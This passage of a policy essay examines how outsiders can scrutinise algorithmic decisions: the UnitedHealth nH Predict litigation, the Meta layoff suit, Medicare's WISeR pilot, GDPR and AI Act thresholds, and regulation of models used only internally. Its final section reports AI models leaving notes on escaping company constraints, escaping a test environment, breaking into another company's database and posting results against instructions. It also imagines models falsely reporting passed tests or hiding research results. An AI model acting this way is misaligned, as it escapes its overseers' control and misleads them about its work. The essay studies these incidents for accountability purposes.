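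Even if a company has good reason to protect its formula, most of the people it turns away don't need the formula. A patient who wants to contest a decision needs the report and the facts that staff entered, since one wrong answer about her ability to walk could change the estimate. An auditor checking accuracy needs thousands of old predictions and the patients' outcomes, and could measure the errors without seeing any code. Giving patients a right to their own reports and auditors access to the predictions would therefore remove most of the barrier.

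In December 2022, Medicare officials proposed to stop insurers from denying care based on proprietary criteria that traditional Medicare does not use. Insurers could still write their own criteria if they based them on published evidence. The proposal dealt with the grounds for a denial and would not have shown patients what the software predicted.

### What the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over

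The families' lawsuit, *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, began in November 2023. Gene Lokken, who was 91, had broken a leg and an ankle. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year, until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. The plaintiffs want to represent everyone who lost coverage because of nH Predict.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The contract claims survived because UnitedHealth had told members in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. Without that promise, the whole case might have been dismissed.

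UnitedHealth then tried to limit the first stage of discovery to whether the tool had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' cases. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused, and on 9 March 2026 she ruled on seven categories of documents and information in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026):

| Category | Result | UnitedHealth must supply | Refused |
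|---|---|---|---|
| A. Policies on care after hospital | Narrowed | Policies and training for nursing home claims since 2017; documents discussing or analysing nH Predict | Documents on facilities that do not use the tool; a broad request about compliance with medical standards |
| B. Development and use of nH Predict | Narrowed | How it works, its goals, whether the design was meant to supplant doctors' decisions, and who developed it | Data, rules, source code and the medical guidelines behind it |
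| C. Purchase of naviHealth and finances | Narrowed | Papers on buying naviHealth to handle these claims, and projected savings | General figures on value, revenue and profit |
| D. Investigations | Narrowed | Papers on government investigations of nH Predict or other AI used for these claims | Internal investigations related to other algorithms or AI tools |
| E. Staff incentives | Narrowed | Evaluation, pay and discipline documents since November 2017 for coordinators and doctors who make care recommendations | The same documents for all other naviHealth employees |
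| F. Internal oversight | Granted | The AI Review Board's papers on nH Predict, and its members' names | Nothing |
| G. Staff behind notices ending coverage | Narrowed | Contact details of staff involved in 300 patients' cases; names of everyone who trained staff to use nH Predict | Details of the thousands of other staff |

UnitedHealth had argued that the source code was irrelevant, and Elkins agreed. The surviving claims concern who made the decisions, so the plaintiffs could win without showing that any forecast was wrong. Discovery will therefore give them evidence that testing the model could not, such as how managers judged the staff who used it, but they will not be able to rerun the model.

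No court has found that nH Predict denied anyone care, and Elkins expressly left that question for later. Her order cites a Senate investigation, which reported that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But UnitedHealth began using the contractor's staff and software at the same time, so the figures don't show which caused the increase.

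### Why the reversal rate is not an error rate

The complaint alleges that about 90 percent of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, and that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. Social media posts about the case often present the first figure as nH Predict's error rate, but it covers only the denials that were appealed. If UnitedHealth issued 10,000 denials, patients would appeal 20 and win 18. Even if each reversal corrected a mistake, the appeals would not show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. The share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18 percent to almost 100 percent.

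In *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 18 percent of denials, and insurers reversed 95 percent of those, or at least 17 percent of all denials. That is a serious problem even if every other denial was correct. Among appealed denials by naviHealth, the reversal rate was 97 percent.

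People who appeal are not a random sample. They may have stronger cases or a relative with time to make phone calls, while the sickest patients may be unable to appeal at all. An insurer may also reverse a denial because the appeal included new medical evidence, so the first decision could have been reasonable given the evidence then on file.

A wrong denial also doesn't necessarily mean that the forecast was wrong. The inspectors counted decisions on whether patients could enter a facility, and UnitedHealth says coordinators have not used nH Predict for those decisions since May 2023. If so, the 97 percent figure measures the decisions of naviHealth's reviewers, not the performance of its software. To measure the tool's part, independent clinicians would have to reassess a random sample of cases, including ones nobody appealed, and compare their conclusions with the forecasts.

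### Confidentiality clauses and sealed papers

Most of what the public knows about the 1 percent target comes from people who took a risk by talking. Two of the three former employees who described the target to STAT asked for anonymity because they feared professional and legal consequences. A nursing home director also asked for anonymity, to protect the home's relationship with the insurers. Confidentiality clauses and commercial dependence can silence the people who see a tool in daily use. Legal protection for whistleblowers would help only some of them, because others, like the director, fear losing business.

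Companies also owe confidentiality to one another. UnitedHealth objected to releasing documents from before July 2019 partly because they would reveal information about naviHealth's other customers and their patients. Elkins still ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents going back to 2017, because changes in its practices around the time the tool was introduced were relevant.

Material a company hands over in discovery goes to the other side's lawyers and becomes public only if someone files it in open court. Even then, a judge can seal it. Earlier in the same case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota sealed papers that contained personal health information, but the parties had already filed redacted versions that anyone could read. In July 2026, Elkins permanently sealed another document, which the companies had filed under temporary seal with their arguments against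 discovery, according to the court's *Order on Motion to Seal* (2026). Redaction addresses the privacy objection and leaves the rest of a document open, so it keeps much less from other patients and researchers than sealing does.

### The Meta layoffs and private arbitration

In May 2026 Meta told nearly 8,000 employees, about 10 percent of its workforce, that it was laying them off. Twenty-six of them sued anonymously in July. They allege that Meta used AI systems, records of keystrokes and computer activity, measures of how much each employee used AI, and partly algorithmic performance rankings to help choose whom to lay off. All 26 had taken protected leave, such as medical or parental leave. CBS News' *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs* reports their argument that nobody can build up such scores while on leave.

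Meta rejects the whole account. Its spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that such decisions "were and are made by people, not AI" (*Meta accused of using AI to pick employees with medical conditions*, 2026). That statement could be true even if those people consulted AI-generated scores, but Meta also filed court declarations that it had not used AI in any way in terminating these workers. Judge William Orrick called the declarations "unequivocal" (Courthouse News, *No immediate relief for Meta workers claiming AI fired them*).

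On 17 July, Orrick refused to halt the layoffs. He found that losing a job was not the kind of irreparable harm that justifies an emergency order. He also pointed to the workers' lack of evidence, writing that "they were not in the rooms where it happened" (Wiessner, 2026, *Meta Employees' Lawsuit Shows That if AI Fires You*). Almost anyone who suspects that software influenced a decision about them is in the same position. Orrick said he might reconsider if the workers produced evidence of whether and how Meta had used AI improperly, but Meta holds any such evidence. At a hearing on 24 August, he still doubted that they would win (Miller, 2026, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*).

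As a condition of employment, the workers had signed agreements to settle disputes by *arbitration*, in which a private decision-maker replaces the judge and jury, so the court would not decide whether their main claims are true. *Wave of the Future* (2026) reports that the workers could ask the court only for temporary relief and have already started arbitration. Each worker must bring a separate case.

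The workers want an independent audit of how Meta selected people for dismissal, and Orrick suggested that they could pursue it in arbitration. An arbitrator may well order Meta to hand over records, but the process is confidential. If one worker's case showed that a scoring system penalised parental leave, the other people it had scored might never find out. Christine Webber, a lawyer for employees who is not involved in the case, told Wiessner that even someone who proved widespread discrimination would have "no way of sharing that information with other employees". Confidentiality would also hide a finding that Meta had used no AI, which the company might want to make public.

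Companies defend arbitration as faster and cheaper than court. It could keep those advantages even if the law required arbitrators to publish their findings about an AI system, with workers' names removed. People who never signed an arbitration agreement can already go to court. Job applicants are suing Workday, whose software many employers use for hiring, over alleged discrimination that the company denies. NDTV's *Meta Lawsuit Shows That If AI Fires You* points out that Workday has no arbitration agreements with its customers' applicants.

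A regulator is not a party to these agreements either and could bring its own case. But the Trump administration has told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about neutral-looking practices that harm one group more than others, and CBS News reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has dropped some of them.

### When a contractor holds the public's records

Under the US Freedom of Information Act, federal agencies, unlike private insurers and employers, must release their records to anyone who asks, subject to exemptions that include trade secrets. The Act covers only what the agency holds, so an agency that leaves the data with its contractor may have little to release. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, were in a similar position under state law when they could not list the reports they had written with Draft One.

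Medicare's WISeR pilot is a test of the federal law. Since January 2026, technology companies in six states have used AI to help assess whether traditional Medicare should pay for certain treatments, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. The companies can earn up to 20 percent of what Medicare saves by not paying for care. According to Mondaq (2026), the pilot's official page states that "appropriately licensed clinicians" determine all recommendations for non-payment.

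That statement may be accurate, but it does not cover what the clinicians see first, how long they spend on a case or how often they depart from the software's recommendation. In late January, the Electronic Frontier Foundation asked for records on the pilot's design, safeguards, vendors and performance. The foundation says it received no answer, and it sued the Medicare agency on 25 March. It also alleges in its complaint that the AI review has led to unusually many denials, but it is asking the court only for the records, not to stop the pilot.

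EFF has since obtained some documents, which the Center for Health & Democracy, an advocacy group, describes in HEALTH CARE un-covered. They show that the Arizona contractor, Zyter, works through a consortium of four companies, including the data company Palantir. Companies applying to join the pilot also claimed that large insurers, including Aetna, Cigna and Humana, already use Palantir's products, partly for "decision support". Applicants had an interest in making their partners sound established, so the insurers would need to confirm those claims.

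The papers therefore partly showed who runs the system in Arizona. The center's account of them mentions no record of what the software recommended in a particular case. The center does report that one contractor in Washington state had approved only 47 percent of requests by 30 March, but that figure reflects the clinicians' judgment and the quality of the requests as well as the software's effect.

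This barrier blocks patients and researchers, and may also block the agency itself if it never secured access to its contractor's data. Medicare could remove the barrier from later contracts by requiring each company to keep decision records and deliver them on request. Patients' names and genuine trade secrets could still be redacted before the records are published.

### Lawsuits and records requests as means of detection

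Lawsuits are slow. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the *Lokken* case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, more than four years after it began. That date may slip, because earlier deadlines in the case have moved. Elkins gave UnitedHealth 21 days to produce the documents she had ordered. Hilton's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that the company got an extension to 29 April. UnitedHealth then asked for more time. In September, Elkins postponed another deadline and told both sides to propose new dates for the rest. A trial would also examine an old arrangement, since UnitedHealth says it stopped using the tool for admission decisions six months before the families sued.

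EFF's request was much quicker and cost far less than a class action, and it produced useful documents within months, although EFF, unlike most patients, has its own lawyers. Dolores Millam's daughter told STAT that she made about 100 phone calls after UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for her mother's nursing home care. The bill was almost $40,000, and they won their appeal with help from a Wisconsin agency that assists older people.

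Few lawyers could afford to spend four years on a claim of that size. By February 2026, UnitedHealth had already produced nearly 55,000 pages for the opposing lawyers to read. A class action makes the work worthwhile by combining thousands of claims, but an arbitration agreement usually prevents people from bringing one. The people with the smallest individual losses are therefore the least likely to get a system examined, even if there are many of them.

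Lawsuits and records requests are also little use for finding a system that nobody has heard of, though they can reveal a great deal about one already under suspicion. By the summer of 2015, naviHealth was managing care for more than 2 million people. It advertised its technology to insurers, but the tool was little known among patients. STAT's investigation started with a tip from an employee at a small nursing home, according to Goldsmith Awards' *Denied by AI*, and the families sued eight months after the first article. EFF knew what to ask for because Medicare had announced WISeR.

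Routine data can raise suspicion without a tip. The HHS inspector general compared 19 Medicare Advantage insurers and found that naviHealth denied 14 percent of requests for nursing home admission, compared with 11 percent when insurers handled requests themselves. The inspector general recommended that Medicare regularly collect data on each request, including which contractor handled it. An auditor could use that data to find a company with unusual results, but would still have to ask which tools its staff were using.

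## When does adding a human take a system outside the rules?

Many laws on automated decisions apply only when a system makes a decision alone or heavily influences it, although a law could instead require companies to disclose which tools their staff use. UnitedHealth and Meta both responded to lawsuits by saying that humans make the decisions. Under the narrower laws, that response can determine whether a company has to disclose the tool at all.

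The threshold differs between laws. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The EU's AI Act exempts some systems that do not "materially influence" a decision, and whether New York City's hiring law applies also depends on how much a tool contributes. To apply any of these tests, someone has to find out what the human did, and an organisation with a stake in the answer usually holds the evidence.

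### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and that have legal effects on them or affect them to a similar degree. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment "without any human intervention" as an example. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

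The organisation must also tell people that it makes decisions this way and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". If a human takes part in the decision, the organisation can argue that neither duty applies.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for an explanation, the agency disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to say which facts it had used and how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It also said its customers made the actual decisions. OQ complained to Hesse's data-protection commissioner in 2018 and lost. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the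 question to the CJEU.

The CJEU ruled in December 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The CJEU treated the decision as happening when software at the credit agency SCHUFA calculated the score, so it did not settle how much a loan officer must do before a bank's own decision stops being "solely" automated.

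The court also wanted to stop companies from avoiding Article 22 by dividing the work between them. If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation, and the bank could not have supplied one because lenders generally don't know how the score works.

The result depends on a factual finding about how lenders behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A credit agency whose customers often lend to people with poor scores might win a similar case. The rule may also change. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR covers automated decisions (MediaLaws, *The EDPB and the EDPS issue a second joint opinion*), and negotiations on it were expected to continue well into 2027 (Mondaq, *Digital Omnibus on AI*).

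### The AI Act's exemption for minor tasks

Annex III of the AI Act lists uses in eight areas, including hiring and public benefits, that normally make a system "high-risk". Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply to the developer or deployer of an exempt system.

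To qualify, a system must meet at least one of four conditions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrates them with examples, some of which appear here:

| Condition in Article 6(3) | Could be exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The system performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
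| (b) It improves the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Proposing a substantially different result |
| (c) It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier assessment without proper human review | Checking anonymised hiring decisions for bias | Evaluating the personal characteristics of the recruiters |
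| (d) It performs a preparatory task for an assessment | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome in the case |

The European Commission wants these conditions read narrowly. A developer cannot obtain the exemption just by requiring a human to take part, because the human's role matters only as evidence that the system's own task is minor. A developer also cannot obtain it by dividing a system into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission would assess them together if their combined output materially influences a decision.

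Systems that profile people can never use the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Merely grouping people by age or height does not necessarily count.

The hypothetical benefits agency's tool would fail on both grounds, even with the official's signature. It recommends an outcome and evaluates a claimant's health to do so.

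The European Commission acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The developer first classifies its own system, but national authorities can review that classification, order corrections and fine a developer that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. For systems listed in Annex III, the high-risk duties apply only from 2 December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A system already in use by then is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities have a separate rule.

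### One hiring tool under both tests

Suppose 400 people apply for a job at a warehouse company. A vendor's tool reads their CVs, predicts how well each person would do the job and ranks them. A recruiter invites 20 people to interview and sends the other 380 a rejection email signed with her name.

The recruiter might have opened only the top 40 files and chosen 20 people from those. Or she might have read all 400 files, made her choices, and only then looked at the ranking, without changing her mind.

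| | Opened only the top 40 | Read all 400 first |
|---|---|---|
| Invited from the top 40 | 20 | 12 |
| Invited from the other 360 | 0 | 8 |
| Rejected among the other 360 | 100% | 98% |
| Does GDPR Article 22 apply? | Probably | Probably not |
| Is the tool high-risk under the AI Act? | Yes | Yes |

In the first version, nobody considered the 360 people at the bottom of the list, so their rejections look automated even though the recruiter signed them. The company could reply that she chose where to stop reading and was free to open any file. In the second version, the tool influenced nothing. A recruiter who spends 20 seconds on each file with the score on the screen would fall somewhere between the two versions.

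The rejection rates barely distinguish the two versions. In *SCHUFA*, the finding that low scores led to refusal "in almost all cases" was strong evidence because it described what banks did with loan applications. But this employer rejects 95 percent of applicants whatever the tool does, so a low rank will nearly always precede a rejection. A court would need to know which files the recruiter opened, when she saw the ranking and whether she then changed any of her choices. Only the employer has those records, if anyone kept them. The applicants all receive the same email, so they can't tell from it how the recruiter used the ranking.

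The contract between the companies might matter too. The question in *SCHUFA* concerned two "controllers", organisations that each decide why and how to process personal data. If the warehouse company controls the processing and the vendor only follows its instructions, a court has no separate agency whose score it could treat as the decision. The applicants could still argue that the employer itself decided automatically, but the CJEU's reasoning about a gap between two companies would help them less.

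An applicant not covered by Article 22 can still use the GDPR to ask any organisation whether it holds personal data about them and to obtain a copy, which might include a score. OQ learned her score from SCHUFA before any court had ruled on her case. But she knew which company to ask, and a job applicant may not know that a score exists.

The question is simpler under the AI Act because the tool profiles applicants. The European Commission lists nearly the same tool as an example of a high-risk system, even though recruiters in the example can review and override its rankings. The company therefore cannot avoid the high-risk rules by showing that its recruiter is careful.

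But the Act's test can depend on facts that only the deployer knows. Suppose the vendor instead sells a tool that organises CVs into a searchable database. The Commission's draft treats such a tool as exempt. The warehouse company then connects the tool to a general-purpose chatbot and asks the chatbot for the ten best candidates. The vendor has described its product accurately and may never learn about the chatbot.

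Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer can take on the developer's duties if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The warehouse company might therefore have become responsible for a high-risk system without telling the vendor, the authorities or the applicants. An inspector who read only the vendor's documents would see the system described as a filing tool.

Those documents can still reveal some false claims. If a vendor's terms of service forbid ranking candidates but its advertisements promote it, the European Commission would treat ranking as part of the tool's purpose. Comparing the documents works against a vendor whose materials contradict each other, but not against an employer that quietly finds a new use for an honestly described product.

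### The dispute over registering exempted systems

A developer that claims the exemption must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The European Commission proposed to drop the registration requirement in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a package of amendments to the AI Act. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* gives the example of a tool that does preparatory work before a human steps in. Under the proposal, its developer would still have had to assess the risk, but not register the tool.

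Two EU data-protection bodies objected to the change in January 2026: the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. EDPB and EDPS (2026) warned that the change would significantly weaken accountability and encourage developers to claim undeserved exemptions to avoid public scrutiny. According to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, they also warned that it would make it harder for organisations to check a tool before using it.

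Their warning about incentives is a prediction that nobody can test until developers start claiming exemptions under rules that are in force. It is plausible, however, because the developer decides whether its own system is exempt and saves money by deciding that it is. The written assessment is a weak safeguard on its own, because an authority can demand to see it only after learning that the system exists and that its developer has claimed an exemption.

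The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both restored the duty to register, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing with the same name as the proposal. Parliament approved the amended text in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) says the compromise streamlines what developers must enter, to reduce their costs. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) likewise reports that the duty remains but with simpler information requirements.

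The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, confirms that Article 6(4) still requires a developer to document its assessment before it puts the system on the market or into service, give that document to the authorities on request, and register the system. The European Commission now encourages deployers to check the database before they buy an exempted tool.

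### Why laws have thresholds

Most software used in hiring does not need a risk assessment. The Commission's examples of exempt tools include one that schedules interviews and one that acknowledges applications by email. If the full high-risk rules applied to every such tool, small employers would pay for paperwork that protects nobody, and inspectors would have less time for tools that rank people.

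Another reason for a high threshold is that Article 22 does much more than require disclosure. The CJEU described it as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it. A very broad reading would therefore make many ordinary uses of software unlawful unless an exception applied.

Real human judgement can also be a safeguard. A recruiter who has read a file can notice that a gap in employment was parental leave, and can explain her choice afterwards. The remedies in Article 22 of the GDPR include the right to have a human intervene, which would add little if a competent person had already considered the case properly. Exempting decisions that get this kind of review gives employers a reason to pay for it.

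Even a careless human review can take a system outside the rules. An employer could have its recruiters open every file for a few seconds, which would help its legal position much more than it would help the applicants. A reviewer who tries to judge independently may still defer to the tool, as the radiologists did when they accepted wrong suggestions. An applicant who wants to rely on Article 22 must show what happened inside the company before she can claim a right to be told about it.

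Errors in minor tasks can also cause serious harm, as when the benefits agency's scanner dropped pages from medical reports. The Commission cites scanning files and converting them to text as an example of a narrow procedural task. It would withhold the exemption if the scanning software were part of a larger system that influenced the decision, but an assessor would have to know how the software was connected to that system.

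### Testing influence, or ignoring the human's role

One alternative is to ask how much a tool changes decisions. European law has moved some way towards this. In its draft guidelines on hiring, the European Commission counts a system as evaluating candidates if it "appreciably influences" the process, even if it does not determine who gets the job. For decisions about existing workers, the Commission includes cases where a manager formally decides but relies significantly on the system's output.

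These readings still depend mostly on what the developer intended the system to do. Testing its actual influence would require evidence from its use, for example from the experiment described earlier, in which the benefits agency hides the tool's advice in a random half of cases. Such a test would distinguish the two recruiters, because the ranking changed nothing for the one who had already made her choices.

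A single vacancy is too small for such an experiment. Suppose the warehouse company hid the rankings of half of the 360 lower-ranked applicants. If the recruiter chose at the careful recruiter's rate when she couldn't see the rankings, and rejected everyone she could see was ranked low, she would invite four of the 180 people with hidden rankings and none of the other 180. Yet if the rankings had no effect, all four invitations would fall in the same half about one time in eight. The company would have to combine many vacancies, and a small employer may never have enough.

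A regulator also cannot apply an influence test before anyone has bought the product, because the test measures how recruiters use it. The result may change as recruiters get used to the product. The test would work better for auditing large deployers than for deciding who has to disclose a tool.

The other option is to impose some duties regardless of what the human does, as California's law on AI-written police reports and New Jersey's ruling on face recognition do. Neither requires the defendant to prove first that the software influenced an officer.

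An equivalent rule for hiring could require employers to tell applicants if software scores or ranks them, and to keep the ranking, a log of the files opened and the final decisions. It would not cover scheduling tools and acknowledgement emails, which do not assess anyone. The stricter duties, including Article 22's prohibition, could keep their thresholds.

Under such a rule, applicants might receive so many notices that they stop reading them, and they might distrust a careful recruiter because she had software. The logs would also record how carefully employees work, so employers' use of them to monitor staff would need limits. But an employer could no longer avoid telling applicants about a ranking by pointing to the person who signed the email.

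## What can outsiders know about models used only inside the companies that build them?

Laws on automated decisions cover decisions about particular people, such as job applicants, and how they apply depends on what a human added to the decision. Much of what an AI company does with its own models involves no such decision. For example, an engineer might ask an unreleased model to repair some training software, glance at the result and accept it. No outsider has lost a job or an allowance, so nobody has a reason to complain, appeal or sue.

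When a company uses a model only internally, it is the developer, the deployer and the intermediary. An inspector looking into a hiring tool could compare the vendor's account with the employer's, but for an internal model there is only the one company's account. Nearly everything outsiders know about such models comes from the company or from people who work there.

### How an unreleased model affects the world

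In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced AI systems to appear inside companies first, and some never to leave. Companies have to test a model before they sell it, but they also have a commercial motive to keep it internal. AI researchers are their scarcest and most valuable workers, so a model that can do part of a researcher's job may be worth more to its developer than to any customer. Selling access would also help competitors catch up.

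Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the company's internal code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. OpenAI disclosed that the share of its computing power spent on writing internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months. Outsiders cannot tell exactly what these figures include, such as whether Anthropic counts lines that an engineer later rewrote.

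Internal models also help make their successors. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2", which appears to be more powerful than Mythos, its top model at the time, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Staff use Model 2 heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, and Anthropic said it had no plans to release the model. If some of that data trained a later product, customers could encounter Model 2's mistakes without having heard of the model.

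A model could also influence research decisions. Transformer describes how one might adjust some numbers, hide an inconvenient result or steer researchers towards a dead end. Staff would struggle to notice, because in research nobody knows the right answer in advance. Transformer also cites a Reuters report that a model used inside OpenAI left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's internal constraints. The report does not establish that any later model acted on the notes.

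Some work done with internal models reaches the public under a person's name. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Other mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that helped find it. Outsiders cannot check most training runs or choices between experiments, because the company never publishes them.

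Outsiders learn about internal models most directly through accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that unreleased models had escaped from a test environment and broken into another company's database, that of Hugging Face. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared this to an aeroplane on a test flight falling on people who were not even passengers.

### What a release reveals

Suppose a coding model often reports that its software passed tests that were never run. If the model is on sale, thousands of programmers will find that their software doesn't work, and some will post examples. Academics can then measure how often this happens, journalists can ask the developer about it, and competitors have an incentive to spread the news. This scrutiny can start without the developer disclosing anything. If only the developer's engineers use the model, they may notice the same problem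 and record it in an internal log that no outsider can read.

Kwon and Casper's central argument in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) is that internal use produces none of the signals that a release does, so information leaves the company only when the company chooses to share it.

Testing a company's public product doesn't reliably show how its internal version behaves, because the two can differ greatly. Companies often give researchers "helpful-only" models, which are not trained to refuse harmful requests. They may also let an internal system read private code or start training runs, and employees may be able to rewrite its standing instructions. An outsider with a subscription gets a more restricted system, even if both versions come from the same underlying model.

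Outsiders can learn slightly more than Kwon and Casper suggest. An impressive proof shows them that a capable model exists, and the victim of a model's break-in may notice the intrusion. But a company can publicise a model's achievements and keep quiet about its faults. In May 2026, OpenAI publicised an unreleased model's mathematical ability without mentioning that the model had misbehaved. In July, the company disclosed that the model had ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Transformer estimates that this disclosure came at least ten weeks after the incident. The post was public, but a stranger who found it would probably not have guessed that an OpenAI model had put it there.

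In Scheppele's terms, internal use is a shallow secret, because outsiders know that AI companies test models before releasing them. A particular model can still be a deep secret. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. The model belonged to a new class with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks. Until its existence leaked in late March 2026, shortly before the announcement, an outsider could have asked Anthropic whether it was testing anything new, but would not have known to ask about this model.

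### Unclear scope and moving targets

Kwon and Casper compare the EU's rules, two American state laws and a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They identify three gaps in these laws and rules: their scope is unclear, assessments are fixed in time, and the company knows far more than the regulator.

The scope of the laws is unclear partly because of the word "deploy". Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 existing and proposed laws and found that most could be read as covering use inside a company. California and New York later chose a narrower meaning, under which a developer deploys a model only by making it available to someone else. Both states deal with internal use in separate clauses. One clause requires a large developer to explain how it reviews the risks when deciding to use a model "extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively",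 which might mean 500 engineers using a model for a week or one automated process running day and night for a year.

Another gap in California's law is that only developers whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must send the state summaries of risk from internal use. An investor-funded company with no sales could train a frontier model and use it only for its own research without sending a summary, though it would still have to report certain serious incidents.

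The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but it mentions general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. Under the Act's preamble, a model also counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper conclude that this would cover most internal use. They also argue that the Act's exemption for scientific research does not extend to speeding up the development of a commercial product. Nobody has tested either interpretation.

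Even a clear rule is hard to apply to a model that keeps changing. Released products have versions because customers complain when a product changes while they are using it. A company may train an internal model further on the company's code every few days, give it access to another tool and split it into several variants. Laws in both states let the developer decide which changes are large enough to require a new disclosure, and the European rules give developers similar discretion.

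Small changes to a model can add up to a large one without any of them counting as material. Suppose a model succeeds at 40 percent of some hazardous task when the company assesses it in January. Engineers then make 60 small improvements, each of which raises the success rate by 1 percent of its previous value. By spring the model succeeds about 73 percent of the time. If the company counts only a relative rise of 5 percent or more as material, and compares each version with the one before, it will never record a material change. If it compares each version with the one it last assessed, the fifth improvement will trigger a new assessment. A regulator could therefore fix much of this problem by specifying which version the company must compare against, but it would still depend on the company to run the test.

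### The circular problem

A regulator normally first establishes that a company falls under the law, then demands information, checks compliance and enforces the rules. Kwon and Casper point out that when a company uses a model only internally, the regulator may be unable to complete the first step. To know whether the law applies, it needs to know how much computing power went into the model, what the model can do and how staff use it. But it can demand those facts only from a company that it already knows the law covers.

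A proposed federal law would let the Department of Energy ask a developer for code, training data and the model itself, but officials would first have to know which developer to ask. The law's main sanction, a ban on deployment, would not affect a model used only inside the company. A company could break the law for years before a whistleblower or a later release revealed the violation.

New York requires each large developer to file a statement with its name, addresses, main owners and contact people, and to renew it every two years. The statement does not have to list the company's models, so officials can use it to contact the company but not to find out which models it has.

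For now, it is easier to identify the companies than to find out what models they use internally. Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, and the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code assumed that its strictest duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers. But officials have no reliable way to learn when one of these companies has started using a much more capable model or has given an old one new powers. Regulators in some other industries don't rely on voluntary disclosure. The American nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at power plants, and drug companies must submit their trial plans before they test a new medicine on people.

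### California, New York and the EU compared

California's SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) has applied since 1 January 2026. New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, and the final version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The table uses the amended text (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act, and its *Safety & Security Chapter* (European Commission) covers the most capable models.

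| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Risk from internal use; review when deciding to use a model "extensively internally" | The same | Risk at any stage of a covered model's life, including before release |
| Report | Summary of risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | The same, but the regulator must agree to a different schedule | General description of safety processes; a detailed report on the model only when it goes on the market |
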